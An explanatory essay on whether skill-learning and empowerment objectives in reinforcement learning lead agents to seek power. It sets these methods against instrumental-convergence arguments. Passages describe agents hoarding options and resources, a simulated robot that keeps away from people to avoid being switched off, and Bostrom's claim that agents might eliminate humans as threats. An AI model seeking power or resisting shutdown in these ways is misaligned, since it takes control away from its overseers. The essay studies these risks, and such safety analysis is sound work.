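# Whether task-agnostic control objectives make agents acquire power and preserve options

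## Skill learning, empowerment and the meaning of power-seeking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes the policy to maximize the total reward. A designer usually chooses the reward to suit a particular task, such as points in a game or the distance a simulated robot walks.

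For about a decade, researchers have also trained agents without first giving them a task. The agent learns to bring about many different outcomes, and only later is it asked for a particular one. In the first stage it gains a form of control over its surroundings. AI safety theorists have argued that capable agents with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves, keep their options open and gather resources. Whether an agent trained only to gain control also behaves this way depends largely on what "control" means. It can mean using the control the agent has in its current situation, or moving to a situation where it would have more.

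### Learning skills without a task

In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced DIAYN, one of the best-known methods of this kind. They had practical reasons for training without a reward. In some environments the agent gets no reward until it happens to reach the goal. In others every reward requires a human judgement, and even a reward that a designer can write down may produce the wrong behaviour. So they split training into an unsupervised stage, in which the agent learns skills, and a supervised stage, in which it uses them on a task.

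A skill is a policy that depends on a code, z, as well as on the state. At the start of each episode, the training algorithm draws a code, and the agent acts on it until the episode ends. A reset then returns the agent to a start state, regardless of what it did. The same network behaves differently with different codes, so one value of z may make a simulated animal run and another may make it fall over. The agent's repertoire is the set of all its skills, with the probability of drawing each.

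Training still needs a standard for comparing repertoires. In DIAYN, a good repertoire is one that lets an observer tell which skill the agent is running just by seeing the states it visits. The observer sees states rather than actions because many actions have no visible effect. For example, if a robot arm squeezes a cup without moving it, an observer can't tell how hard it squeezed.

Mutual information captures this by measuring, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills in a building with four rooms. Someone who does not know which skill is running has 2 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to two yes-or-no questions. If every skill ends in its own room, seeing the room identifies the skill, so the mutual information between skill and room is 2 bits. It falls to 1 bit if two skills share one room and the other two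 share another, and to 0 if all four end in the same room. Noise also lowers mutual information. If each skill reaches its own room seven times in ten and otherwise ends in one of the other three at random, only about 0.64 bits remain.

In symbols, with Z for the skill and S for the state,

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill beforehand and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty left after a look at the state. The formula is symmetric, so it also equals H(S) − H(S|Z). Read this way, it is large when the repertoire as a whole covers many states while each skill on its own is predictable. It also follows that extra skills stop helping once the distinguishable outcomes run out. Eight skills in the four-room building still transmit 2 bits at most.

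Training a repertoire to make this quantity large is mutual-information skill learning. The difficulty is that H(Z|S) depends on the true probability of every skill given every state, which nobody can compute in a large environment. DIAYN gets round this with a second network, the discriminator, which receives a state and outputs its guess q(z|s), a probability for each skill. The agent's reward for being in state s while it runs skill z is then

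r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the chance that training draws z. With four equally likely skills and logarithms to base 2, the second term always adds 2. A discriminator that is certain of the right skill therefore yields a reward of 2, and one with no idea, which gives each skill a probability of one quarter, yields 0. If it gives the true skill only one chance in sixteen, the reward is −2. A learned guess can do no better on average than the true probabilities, so the average reward never exceeds the true mutual information. It is a lower bound, and the bound tightens as the discriminator improves.

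The discriminator learns to recognise skills from the states they visit, and the policy learns to visit states where recognition is easy. DIAYN adds a bonus for acting as randomly as possible within each skill, which pushes skills apart because random actions would soon make neighbouring skills hard to distinguish. It also keeps p(z) fixed and uniform. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned p(z) along with the skills. When Eysenbach and colleagues compared the two methods on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the earlier method soon sampled only a handful of skills, because it chose the already distinct ones more often and so trained only those. With the probabilities fixed, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over, without any reward for running.

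### Empowerment

Measuring control in bits predates DIAYN. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity underlying several things that organisms pursue, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank in the group for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Having more of any of these gives the organism more options. They found a parallel in the board game Othello, where strategy improved sharply once players recognized the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them. But counting available actions is too crude a measure, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

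They borrowed a better one from the theory of communication. A channel carries signals from a sender to a receiver, perhaps garbling some on the way. How much information gets through depends partly on how often the sender uses each signal, and the channel's capacity is the largest amount that any choice of frequencies could achieve. In their definition the agent's actions are the signals and its own later sensor readings are what arrives:

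empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state of the sensors n steps later, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over these sequences. Only influence that the agent can perceive counts, so empowerment is zero when its actions make no difference to what it senses. A neurosurgeon may know that you can make a certain neuron fire, but if you never sense the result, that neuron adds nothing to your empowerment.

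In *Empowerment*, a later survey, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show that in a world without chance, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Take a grid on which an agent may step in four directions or stay put. Five moves give 3,125 possible sequences, but on an open floor these lead to only 61 different squares, so the agent's five-step empowerment is about 5.9 bits. In the middle of a long corridor one square wide, the agent can reach 11 squares, or about 3.5 bits. At the corridor's closed end it can reach 6, or about 2.6 bits. Only the agent's position differs between these cases. If the agent could not move at all, its empowerment would be zero, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to its death.

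Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. The action frequencies that achieve the maximum are part of the calculation, but an agent pursuing empowerment need not act on them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about people who share an environment with a robot, calling the maximizer "a device for scoring the state". The title of a later paper on the measure, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), expresses the same idea as advice.

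The 2005 paper describes two ways an agent can raise its empowerment. It can move to the parts of the world where empowerment is highest, or it can change its sensors and actuators so that its actions have more influence on what it senses. Klyubin and colleagues studied the second in their experiments by evolving sensors and actuators for a simple simulated agent. Only the first is relevant to power-seeking by an agent with a fixed body.

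### Using control and having it

Eysenbach and colleagues noted that one can read their objective as empowerment for an agent whose actions are its skills. This reading is natural because both quantities are mutual information between what an agent does and where it ends up. But it can also cause confusion, which Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) try to clear up in *The Geometry of Empowerment* by separating effective empowerment from potential empowerment. (Eysenbach and Levine co-wrote both papers.) They trace the distinction to a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy, who called effective empowerment "actualized".

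Both definitions rest on state occupancy, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state. For a skill z that starts in state s₀, the occupancy of a state s is

(1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | s₀, z)

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. An equivalent picture is to let the skill run and halt it at a random moment, with chance 1 − γ of halting at each step. The occupancy of s is the chance of finding the agent there when it halts. With γ at 0.95 the halt comes after 19 steps on average, so γ sets how far ahead the measure looks. Write S₊ for the state at the halt. Then

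effective empowerment (π, s₀) = I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀)

is the information that a particular set of skills π, each equally likely, actually transmits to the future from the start s₀. It equals the average distance between one skill's occupancy and the occupancy of the whole repertoire, where "distance" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Potential empowerment is the most that any repertoire could transmit from the same start:

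potential empowerment (s₀) = max over π and p(z) of I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀)

This departs from the 2005 formula by replacing fixed sequences of actions with skills, which let the agent react to what happens on the way, and by replacing the fixed number of steps with a random halting time. It keeps the formula's essential feature, which is that taking the maximum makes the result a property of the state rather than of particular skills. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, a measure of a state, from effective empowerment, a measure of a set of policies from that state.

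Once every state has a score, one can use the score as a reward. The result is a different kind of agent, with a single policy and no code, which maximizes the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ × potential empowerment (sₜ)

and so collects reward at every step for being somewhere with a great deal to offer.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* illustrates the difference between effective and potential empowerment with a hiker on a mountain. The mountain is easier to descend than to climb, and many trails lead down from the peak. Skills with high effective empowerment take the hiker down different trails, so anyone who later meets the hiker can tell which skill was running. The policy that takes potential empowerment as its reward climbs to the peak and stays there. If four trails end in four different valleys, the skills that descend them transmit about 2 bits, but they leave the hiker in one valley, with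 the climb to repeat before the other three are within reach. The hiker who stays on the peak could transmit 2 bits at any step but transmits none, because they always do the same thing.

A skill learner that trained perfectly from the peak would reach an effective empowerment equal to the peak's potential empowerment, which is by definition the best that any repertoire can achieve from there. But the training set-up put the hiker on the peak. As Ji and colleagues point out, skill-learning methods generally take the start state as fixed and improve what the agent does from it. An agent that seeks potential empowerment instead moves to states where that potential is higher. The objectives of existing skill learners differ in detail from effective empowerment (DIAYN, for one, scores every state along the way and adds a bonus for randomness), but they too improve what the agent does from a given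 start state. *Scaling Empowered Agents* states that "skill learning is not empowerment".

### Instrumental convergence and three tests

The argument that capable agents will seek power comes from a different literature, on agents that have goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts these "drives". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value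 on its own existence. It also has a reason to acquire matter, energy and computing power, since these can serve almost any goal. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because people can do things for instrumental reasons, such as filing tax returns, without any drive to do them. He also noted that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent if, for example, its technology is poor or rivals got there first.

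This argument fits a skill learner awkwardly, because a skill learner has no final goal in the ordinary sense. But its reward is the discriminator's score, so we can still ask whether survival and resources are good ways to raise that score. Three aspects of its behaviour are relevant to this question.

The first behavior to examine is how the agent treats irreversible states, from which it can no longer reach some of its earlier options. The extreme case is a dead end, such as the agent's own destruction, which it cannot leave at all. An agent that seeks power should avoid irreversible states unless it gains enough by entering them. Counting how often the agent falls into a pit is weak evidence either way. It might avoid the pit because the pit looks the same whichever skill led there, which makes the discriminator's score low, rather than because the pit has no exit. A fair test offers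 two destinations that are equally easy to tell apart from the rest, only one of which the agent can leave.

A power-seeking agent should also move to positions from which it can influence more of what happens, and collect things that widen its later choices, even if this sets it back in the meantime. In one DIAYN experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a hallway that opened into a large room. Its skills overlapped in the hallway, so they learned to leave it for the room, where they could spread out. The agent passed through the position with the most options, then gave those options up as each skill went to its own part of the room. An onlooker who saw only the first few steps would mistake this for a move to a better position. Going to such a position and holding it would count as power-seeking, as would taking a resource and keeping it in reserve.

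The third place to look is the repertoire itself, which may include skills that destroy things or take options away from others. Bostrom concluded that even an agent with a goal as innocent as calculating the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself, including human beings. A skill learner might destroy things for a simpler reason. A smashed vase is easy to tell from a whole one, so smashing it makes a skill easy to identify. The harm could be just as real, but such a skill would be evidence only that its results are distinctive. The half-cheetah's repertoire, for example, included falls as well as runs and flips, and a fall would not be considered power-seeking. Evidence that destruction was instrumental would have to show more, such as that it cleared an obstacle or disabled another agent and so left the skill learner with more control than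 before.

There are three competing views of what these tests should find. The first is that maximizing control produces power-seeking directly, because an agent trained to control its future will do better if it survives, gathers resources and moves to states that offer more control. The second is that skill learning uses control without increasing it, because the objective rewards reaching distinguishable outcomes from a given start, typically at the outer edges of what is reachable, and doesn't reward having options still open at the end. The third is that pretraining supplies abilities, and the agent starts to seek power when it is later rewarded for a task. The third view is what one would expect from the theorems of Alexander Turner and co-authors on POWER, which is the best return attainable from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions.

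## The view that maximizing control produces power-seeking directly

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that agents will want survival and resources as means to some further goal. How much they want them depends on the goal. An agent whose only aim is to switch off a light and then stop has little use for money. But if an agent is trained to maximize control, with its own potential empowerment as the reward, this view holds that it seeks power for its own sake. Having options is already its goal, so it needs no further purpose to make survival or resources worthwhile, and it never reaches a point where it has finished.

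### Options as the reward

The agent's reward at each step is the potential empowerment of its current state, with later rewards discounted by γ. The argument starts with the agent's destruction, after which its empowerment is 0 bits at every step and it receives no further reward. Salge and Polani point out in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017) that designers therefore need not add a penalty for dying.

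The agent also has a reason to move. In the earlier grid example, it had about 3.5 bits in the middle of a corridor, 2.6 at the closed end and 5.9 on an open floor. With γ at 0.95, a constant reward adds up to 20 times its value per step, so staying in the corridor forever is worth about 70. Suppose the agent could reach an open floor after ten steps in a cramped passage worth 2.6 bits a step. The passage would yield about 21 and the open floor about 71, for a total of about 92, so the agent should go even though its reward falls for the first ten steps.

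Tools and materials work in the same way, since anything that doubles the number of outcomes an agent can bring about adds one bit of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues note that on a uniform grid, empowerment grows only slowly as the agent looks further ahead, but it jumps when an object the agent can manipulate comes within range. Each further bit takes another doubling, so the incentive to gather more tools and materials weakens as the agent accumulates them, but it never reaches zero.

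Finally, the agent should preserve the options it has. Salge and Polani give the example of a cliff. An empowerment maximizer may prefer to stand where it could jump off, because jumping is one more option, but it won't jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back. If its footing is unreliable, it will stay a little way back from the edge.

This is a strong argument, but the agent would still risk destruction for a large enough gain. Suppose a shortcut would put the agent on the open floor at once, for a total of about 118, but might destroy it. The agent would prefer the shortcut to the safe passage if the risk of destruction were below roughly one in five.

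### Who holds the view

In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a "universal utility" that could guide an organism when it has no more specific drive. They suggested that evolution may produce organisms that come close to maximizing empowerment, though they thought it unlikely that organisms calculate and maximize it directly. They also suggested that drives such as hunger may be condensed forms of the same principle. Their main example was a pole hinged to a moving cart. Once the pole leans past a critical angle, no available push can affect where it ends up, and empowerment drops to zero. A controller that always chose the next state with the most empowerment kept the pole upright, although nobody had given it that task.

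They defend this behaviour on instrumental grounds. An agent with an upright pole can easily let it fall to the right if that turns out to be the goal, whereas an agent with a fallen pole cannot raise it again. A highly empowered state is therefore a good one to be in before a goal appears. But an agent rewarded for empowerment will stay in such a state even if no goal ever appears.

How strongly an agent that maximizes control seeks power depends on how far ahead it looks. Klyubin and colleagues describe a predator that spends time and energy on a hunt, which lowers its empowerment in the short term, but the meal lets it live longer. An agent that maximized only short-term empowerment would never start the hunt.

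Salge and Polani treat empowerment as a general drive for robots, and they hope it will produce something like self-preservation. In one of their simulations, a robot shuts down automatically when it comes too close to a person, so its empowerment near the person is zero. If it maximizes its own empowerment, it will keep its distance. This matters for safety because the robot avoids being switched off, which has the same score as being destroyed, even though nobody programmed it to resist shutdown. Salge and Polani do not conclude that such a robot will always avoid people, since one that expected a person to repair it might approach. They also propose that robots should maximize people's empowerment and people's influence over the robot, as well as the robot's own empowerment.

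Jacob Cannell makes the broadest claim, in his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He equates empowerment with the instrumental goal on which nearly all final goals converge. He writes that agents pursuing their own empowerment will seek knowledge, wealth, immortality, status and influence, and that a purely selfish one would be the dangerous kind of AI that "simply does not care" about people. He proposes that the AI maximize human empowerment instead. He argues that if people's various values all call for options, an AI does not need a detailed model of those values to be useful to them.

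Alignment researchers have also used the same premise to propose minimizing empowerment. If instrumental goals lead agents to acquire empowerment, a designer could give an agent a task and also reward it for keeping its own empowerment low, to try to avoid large side effects. An agent needs some influence to do its task, however, so the designer might minimize its empowerment over most features of the future and exempt the few that the task concerns.

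Both proposals assume that bits of empowerment track power in the ordinary sense, but they do so only roughly. Bits measure the number of distinguishable outcomes, not how much each one matters, so a switch that lights a lamp counts for one bit, the same as a switch that floods a valley. Cannell acknowledges that an agent in a text-based world could get nearly maximal empowerment from a command that repeats whatever it types. He also points out that some fairly short string of characters, sent over the internet today, would give its sender control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A naive calculation counts that money as already within an agent's power, although nobody can work out the string. Cannell recommends measuring influence on the state of the world rather than on the agent's observations, and counting only actions that the agent could feasibly work out. He expects any very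 capable AI to have overcome such problems anyway.

The choice of what to measure also determines what the agent will gather. Salge and Polani observe that an agent that senses only its position will seek only mobility. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues defined empowerment in a survival game over the items the agent carries. They left out its health and hunger because a skill for lowering the agent's own health would otherwise have counted as control. So the basic argument shows that an empowerment maximizer will seek and keep the kinds of options its designer chose to count. Whether those options amount to money, weapons or influence over people depends on the designer's choice and on the environment.

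### Does every ideal agent maximize empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) go further in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, arguing that an ideal agent with an ordinary reward also ends up maximizing empowerment and therefore seeks power intrinsically as well as instrumentally. They contrast this with earlier accounts, including Turner's, that trace power-seeking to reward alone. They report no experiments, so their claim rests entirely on the derivation.

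The ideal agent is AIXI, a theoretical construction by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could describe, weights each one by its prior plausibility and the evidence so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A 2023 variant called Self-AIXI avoids searching through all future action sequences by predicting its own behaviour. The prediction, ζ, is a weighted mixture of candidate policies. Self-AIXI chooses the action with the highest value, assuming it will then behave as ζ predicts.

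Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to this rule, so that the agent chooses the action a with the largest

value(a) − λ log [π\*(a) / ζ(a)]

where π\* is the optimal policy and λ sets the weight of the new term. They describe the term in their abstract as an established part of Self-AIXI, but in their appendix they propose it themselves and note that the original agent has λ = 0. The sign is also unclear, since the appendix makes λ positive in one place and negative in another. They intend the term to draw the agent towards π\*. With a positive λ, however, the rule marks down exactly those actions that π\* favours more than ζ does.

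Their link to empowerment starts from a standard identity. As before, let A be a sequence of actions and S′ the outcome. A learned guess q(A|S′) stands in for p(A|S′), the probability that the agent took those actions given the outcome that followed, just as DIAYN's discriminator guesses the skill. The result is variational empowerment:

E[log q(A|S′) − log p(A)] = I(A; S′) − D

The left side is the score obtained with the guess. On the right, I(A; S′) is the true information between actions and outcome. Hayashi and Takahashi use its maximum, which is the empowerment of the state. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the guess from the true probabilities. As with DIAYN's reward, the score is a lower bound on the information, and the difference between them is D.

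The mathematics is sound up to this point. Hayashi and Takahashi then replace p(A|S′) with the probability that π\* would choose those actions, and q(A|S′) with the probability that ζ would. D becomes the divergence between π\* and ζ, which is their added term averaged over the actions of π\*. They argue that as the agent learns, ζ approaches π\*, D shrinks to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum.

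The replacement substitutes the policy's probability for p(A|S′), which is a different quantity. The policy gives the probability of an action before its outcome, while p(A|S′) gives the probability that the agent took the action once the outcome is known. Suppose an agent in the earlier four-room building picks its room at random. Its policy gives each room a probability of one quarter. Once the agent's final room is known, the probability that it picked that room is 1, and comparing 1 with one quarter gives the 2 bits. If the policy's probability replaces the 1, one quarter is compared with itself and the information is 0.

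The claim that D shrinks to zero has a further problem. The convergence result that Hayashi and Takahashi cite concerns expected reward, and two policies can earn the same reward while choosing different actions. For example, if two routes to a goal are equally long, π\* may always go left while ζ nearly always goes right. Their rewards match, but the divergence between them stays large.

Even the convergence of reward is in some doubt. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) contains a proof that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the assumptions behind the original proof ad hoc. Without those assumptions, they prove that Self-AIXI can eventually come within any chosen margin of the best possible reward if it sometimes acts at random. This result restores much of the performance claim, but it doesn't establish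 how closely the two policies' action probabilities agree.

Even if both steps worked and D fell to zero, variational empowerment would only equal the empowerment of the agent's current state, which could still be low. In a dead end, for example, I(A; S′) is 0. A poor guess gives a score below zero, and as the guess improves, the score rises to 0 and stops. Variational empowerment is then as high as it can be in that state, but the agent is as powerless as before. An agent can therefore improve its estimate of empowerment without moving to a state that has more of it.

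To show that the agent moves toward states with a larger I(A; S′), Hayashi and Takahashi would need a decision rule that favours actions leading to those states. Their rule contains the reward and the comparison of π\* with ζ, but no term for the empowerment of the next state. Once ζ matches π\*, the comparison term vanishes and the agent pursues only reward. It may well seek power then, for the instrumental reasons that Omohundro and Bostrom gave.

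They illustrate their conclusion with a choice between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. They write that a pure reward maximizer might be indifferent, while an agent that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more actions because it has more potential for discovering valuable strategies. But a far-sighted reward maximizer would prefer that region for the same reason, and the agent that seeks empowerment prefers it because the example gives it that goal from the start.

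They also treat empowerment and curiosity as nearly the same drive. Salge and Polani expect the two to differ while an agent is still learning, because an agent that cannot yet predict the effects of its actions in unfamiliar territory will assign that territory low empowerment and may avoid it. The derivation therefore adds little to the simpler argument, which already covers agents whose reward is potential empowerment.

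### What the view must show about skill learners

A skill learner receives a different reward. It runs skills from a start state it did not choose, and its reward is the discriminator's score for those skills. To extend the view to skill learners, its defenders would have to show that surviving, gathering resources and holding a good position raise that score.

Resets make this difficult because the agent loses its position when the next episode begins, so it has no reason to leave itself well placed for the next skill. The argument is more plausible within a single long episode. A skill might pick up a tool early on and use it later to reach an outcome that would otherwise be impossible, and the discriminator would reward the agent for the distinctive result. That would be a case of instrumental convergence, but the tool would be useful only until the skill had produced its result. The view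 makes the stronger prediction that the agent will keep the tool and continue to look for better positions from which to act.

Ji and colleagues did not expect skill learning by itself to make an agent seek control. They trained a second policy to do that, and its reward was an estimate, derived from the skills, of how much control each state offered. They left standard skill learners out of their comparison with earlier methods because those learners do not train such a policy. A defender of the view would therefore have to show that the skill learner's own reward creates an incentive to accumulate control, or that a change to the training set-up, such as removing the resets, does.

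## The view that skill learning uses control without building it up

Defenders of this view can accept that a trained repertoire of skills can give an agent a great deal of control. They claim that the agent gains this control by learning to do more from where it starts. The usual objective does not reward it for moving somewhere better and staying there.

### What a state is worth to a skill

Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. For a skill learner like DIAYN, leaving aside the bonus for randomness, the value of a state to skill z is the expected sum of

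γᵗ [log q(z|sₜ) − log p(z)]

over the steps that follow, with the agent running z the whole time. It depends only on what this one skill will do next. Suppose skill 3 is heading for a closet where the discriminator always recognises it. One route passes through a bare corridor, and another, equally long and equally recognisable, passes through a hall with a hundred other doors. Skill 3 has no reason to prefer the hall. An agent with potential empowerment as its reward would take the route through the hall, and would probably stop there.

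The hundred doors might be useful to other skills, but those skills start after a reset rather than from the hall. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, the separate policy that Ji and colleagues trained to seek control moves the agent before a skill takes over. Their estimate of the agent's potential empowerment rose while this policy acted and fell once a skill began. They describe the policy as gathering empowerment and the skills as using it up. Their traces of this estimate come from a single training run with four skills in each environment, so they don't establish how regular the pattern is.

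Ji and colleagues also tried training the skills and the accumulating policy separately, instead of running them one after the other in the same episode. The agent still learned meaningful skills from the start state. But the accumulating policy no longer reached the centre of an arena, where a simulated four-legged robot has the most room to move, and it did not reliably bring a robot gripper to the blocks it could push. This is probably because skills practised from one place give a poor estimate of how much the agent could do from another. If so, an agent can become very capable from its usual start without learning which other positions would let it do more.

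### Skills as corners of a polytope

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which skills a perfect learner would keep. They describe each policy by its state occupancy, the share of time it spends in each state. In an environment with |S| states, this is a list of |S| numbers that add up to 1, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. With three states, every possible point lies in a triangle whose corners represent spending all the time in a single state. Part of the triangle is usually unreachable, because an agent that starts in one state cannot spend all its time in another.

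The points that policies can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners called vertices. It has no dents, because any blend of two achievable occupancies is also achievable. A policy's average reward is its occupancy of each state times the reward there, summed over the states. This sum is linear in the occupancies, so for any reward function, some vertex achieves the maximum. Every vertex is also optimal for some reward function.

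The average occupancy of the repertoire is also a point in the polytope. Since mutual information is the skills' average distance from that point, a learner should choose policies far from it. Eysenbach and colleagues derive three results from this.

Their Lemma 6.1 states that the skills must lie at vertices, so each one is optimal for some reward function. A policy on the line between two others is nearer to the average than at least one of them, so the learner gains by using the farther one instead. Lemma 6.2 states that all skills with positive probability are equally far from the average, and that no available policy is farther. If one were farther, the learner could transmit more information by choosing it more often.

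Lemma 6.3 limits the number of distinct skills to |S|. The average occupancy has |S| − 1 free coordinates, because its entries must add up to 1, and the common distance is one more unknown, making |S| in total. Each skill adds one equation, so |S| skills are normally enough to determine all the unknowns. The lemma assumes that the vertices are not "concyclic", which rules out extra vertices that happen to lie at exactly the same distance. With 25 states and four actions there could be as many as 10¹⁵ vertices, but the learner would use at most 25 of them, and any further skills would be duplicates. It may use fewer, and in one of the paper's three-state examples it uses only two.

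A vertex is included in the repertoire because it is far from the average, regardless of what the agent could do next. Suppose an agent is at a hub with four rooms, each one step away. It can stay at the hub, or enter a room and remain there. With γ at 0.95, the best repertoire transmits about 2.1 bits and has five skills, one for staying at the hub and one for each room, each used about 20% of the time. The hub is the only place from which all five outcomes are still available, but staying there counts as one distinct outcome, the same as staying in a room. The figures are the same if the doors lock behind the agent.

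*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji and colleagues) extends these results to compare start states. Each start state has its own polytope of achievable occupancies, and its potential empowerment is the polytope's radius. The radius is the distance, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the farthest achievable occupancy and the centre chosen to minimize that distance. A skill learner spreads its skills over the outermost vertices of the polytope it has, while an agent that maximizes potential empowerment looks for a state whose polytope has a larger radius.

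The lemmas assume a perfect learner, an environment with finitely many states, and separate parameters for each skill. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a real agent uses one network for all its skills, which may make some occupancies unreachable. Their main theorem, on preparing for unknown later tasks, makes further assumptions about how the agent adapts. The lemmas still show what the objective favours, which does not include keeping options open.

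### A key inside a single skill

The best reply to this view is that a skill may need a tool to reach its outcome. Lemma 6.1 strengthens the reply, because a skill that is optimal for some reward function behaves like an agent with a goal.

Suppose two rooms are open to an agent and eight more are behind a locked door, with the key somewhere outside. The discriminator receives only the room in which a skill ends. Skills can end in only two rooms without the key, so the repertoire transmits at most 1 bit; fetching the key makes all ten rooms reachable and raises the maximum to log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A learner with ten equally likely skills does best by sending one to each room, so eight of the ten fetch the key. Someone who watched only the first part of each episode would see the agent go for the key 80% of the time, and could easily conclude that it wanted the key for its own sake.

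The two skills that go to the open rooms, however, leave the key where it is. The other eight need it only until the door is open, and could drop it on arrival and score the same. Ji and colleagues instead tested an agent rewarded for potential empowerment, in a small grid where a key gives access to extra squares. The agent fetched the key, carried it to the central square and stayed there. It had no particular square to visit, so it was keeping the key for the access it gave.

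The 80% figure also assumes that only the final state counts. Under effective empowerment a skill may halt at any moment, and DIAYN scores every state along the way, so skills that share a long path are harder to tell apart. Suppose the two open rooms are one step from the start, while the eight skills that use the key follow the same path and separate only at step 20. With γ at 0.95, each of these eight skills halts before the separation about 64% of the time, and its position then reveals at most that it is one of the eight. If all ten skills are equally likely, they transmit about 1.74 bits, compared with 0.95 for the two open rooms alone. If the learner can also adjust how often it uses each skill, the best balance under Lemma 6.2 uses the key skills in about 52% of episodes and raises the total to 1.96 bits. Fetching the key is still rewarded, but the incentive weakens as the shared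 path gets longer.

Real skill learners do manipulate objects on the way to an outcome. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) trained an agent in a six-by-six grid with three movable blocks. The agent first learned only to walk to different squares, and later discovered the blocks. In a typical 15-action run, it pushed the first block down, went round the second to push it up, pushed the third down and then walked to its final position. By the end of training it could reliably bring about some 1,200 different arrangements, or about 10 bits. However, the arrangement of the blocks was part of the outcome, so the agent was not collecting something to use later.

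The strength of the reply depends on how long a skill lasts and how demanding its outcome is. Defenders of the view cannot dismiss the key just because the agent wants it as a means, since Bostrom's argument is also about means. An agent carrying out a skill for years, towards an outcome that required survival, money and allies, would have reason to seek all three, while one carrying out a short skill with an easy outcome would need very little. The objective allows a designer to train either kind of skill.

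### Skills that barely move

An agent can often make its skills distinguishable without access to more rooms, which the locked-door example also overlooks. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, trained DIAYN with 50 skills on the half-cheetah and failed to reproduce the running and flipping in the original paper. Their agent held fixed poses for entire episodes, in some of them lying on its back, barely able to move. The discriminator's error was still low, which suggests that the agent had solved the problem it was trained on.

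The same method worked well on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which learned to stride, hop backwards and tiptoe in place. Božić and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulation's rules. A fall ends the episode for the hopper, and fallen hoppers look much alike whichever skill was running, while the half-cheetah can stay down in many recognisable positions.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, explain why poses are enough to maximize the objective. Mutual information cannot exceed H(Z), the uncertainty about which skill is running, which is about 5.6 bits for 50 equally likely skills. The half-cheetah's state consists of 17 numbers, so 50 slightly different postures are easy to tell apart and reach this maximum, and 50 ways of running would score no higher. Likewise, if the discriminator in the rooms example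 could see exactly where the agent stood, ten spots in the open rooms would identify ten skills, and no skill would need the key.

This supports the view because it follows from the objective itself rather than from poor training. An agent that can earn the maximum reward by bending its knees gains nothing by acquiring resources. But the strength of this support depends on the designer's choices. Adding more skills, or limiting the discriminator's input to features that are hard to change, makes the maximum reward harder to reach.

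Many agents also miss outcomes that would raise their reward. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (Kim, Lee et al., 2023) describes a bias towards familiar states. Suppose the ten skills in the locked-door example at first lead only to the two open rooms, five to each. The discriminator gives the right skill a probability of one fifth, so the reward is 1 bit. When a skill first gets through the locked door, it reaches a room the discriminator hasn't been trained on. If the discriminator gives all ten skills equal probability there, the reward is 0. The reward would rise to 3.32 bits once the discriminator linked that room to that skill, but the first visits lower the agent's reward and so discourage it from returning.

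Kim and colleagues measured the effect by dividing mazes into 100 cells and counting how many the skills reached. DIAYN reached every cell of an empty maze, but only about 52% in a maze with bottlenecks and about 23% with a four-legged robot in a Π-shaped maze. Their method, which uses a skill near unexplored ground to guide the others, reached about 86% in the bottleneck maze and 39% with the robot. Researchers are working to overcome poor exploration, so it is a weak reason to expect skill learners to remain harmless.

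### Learning skills from every state reached

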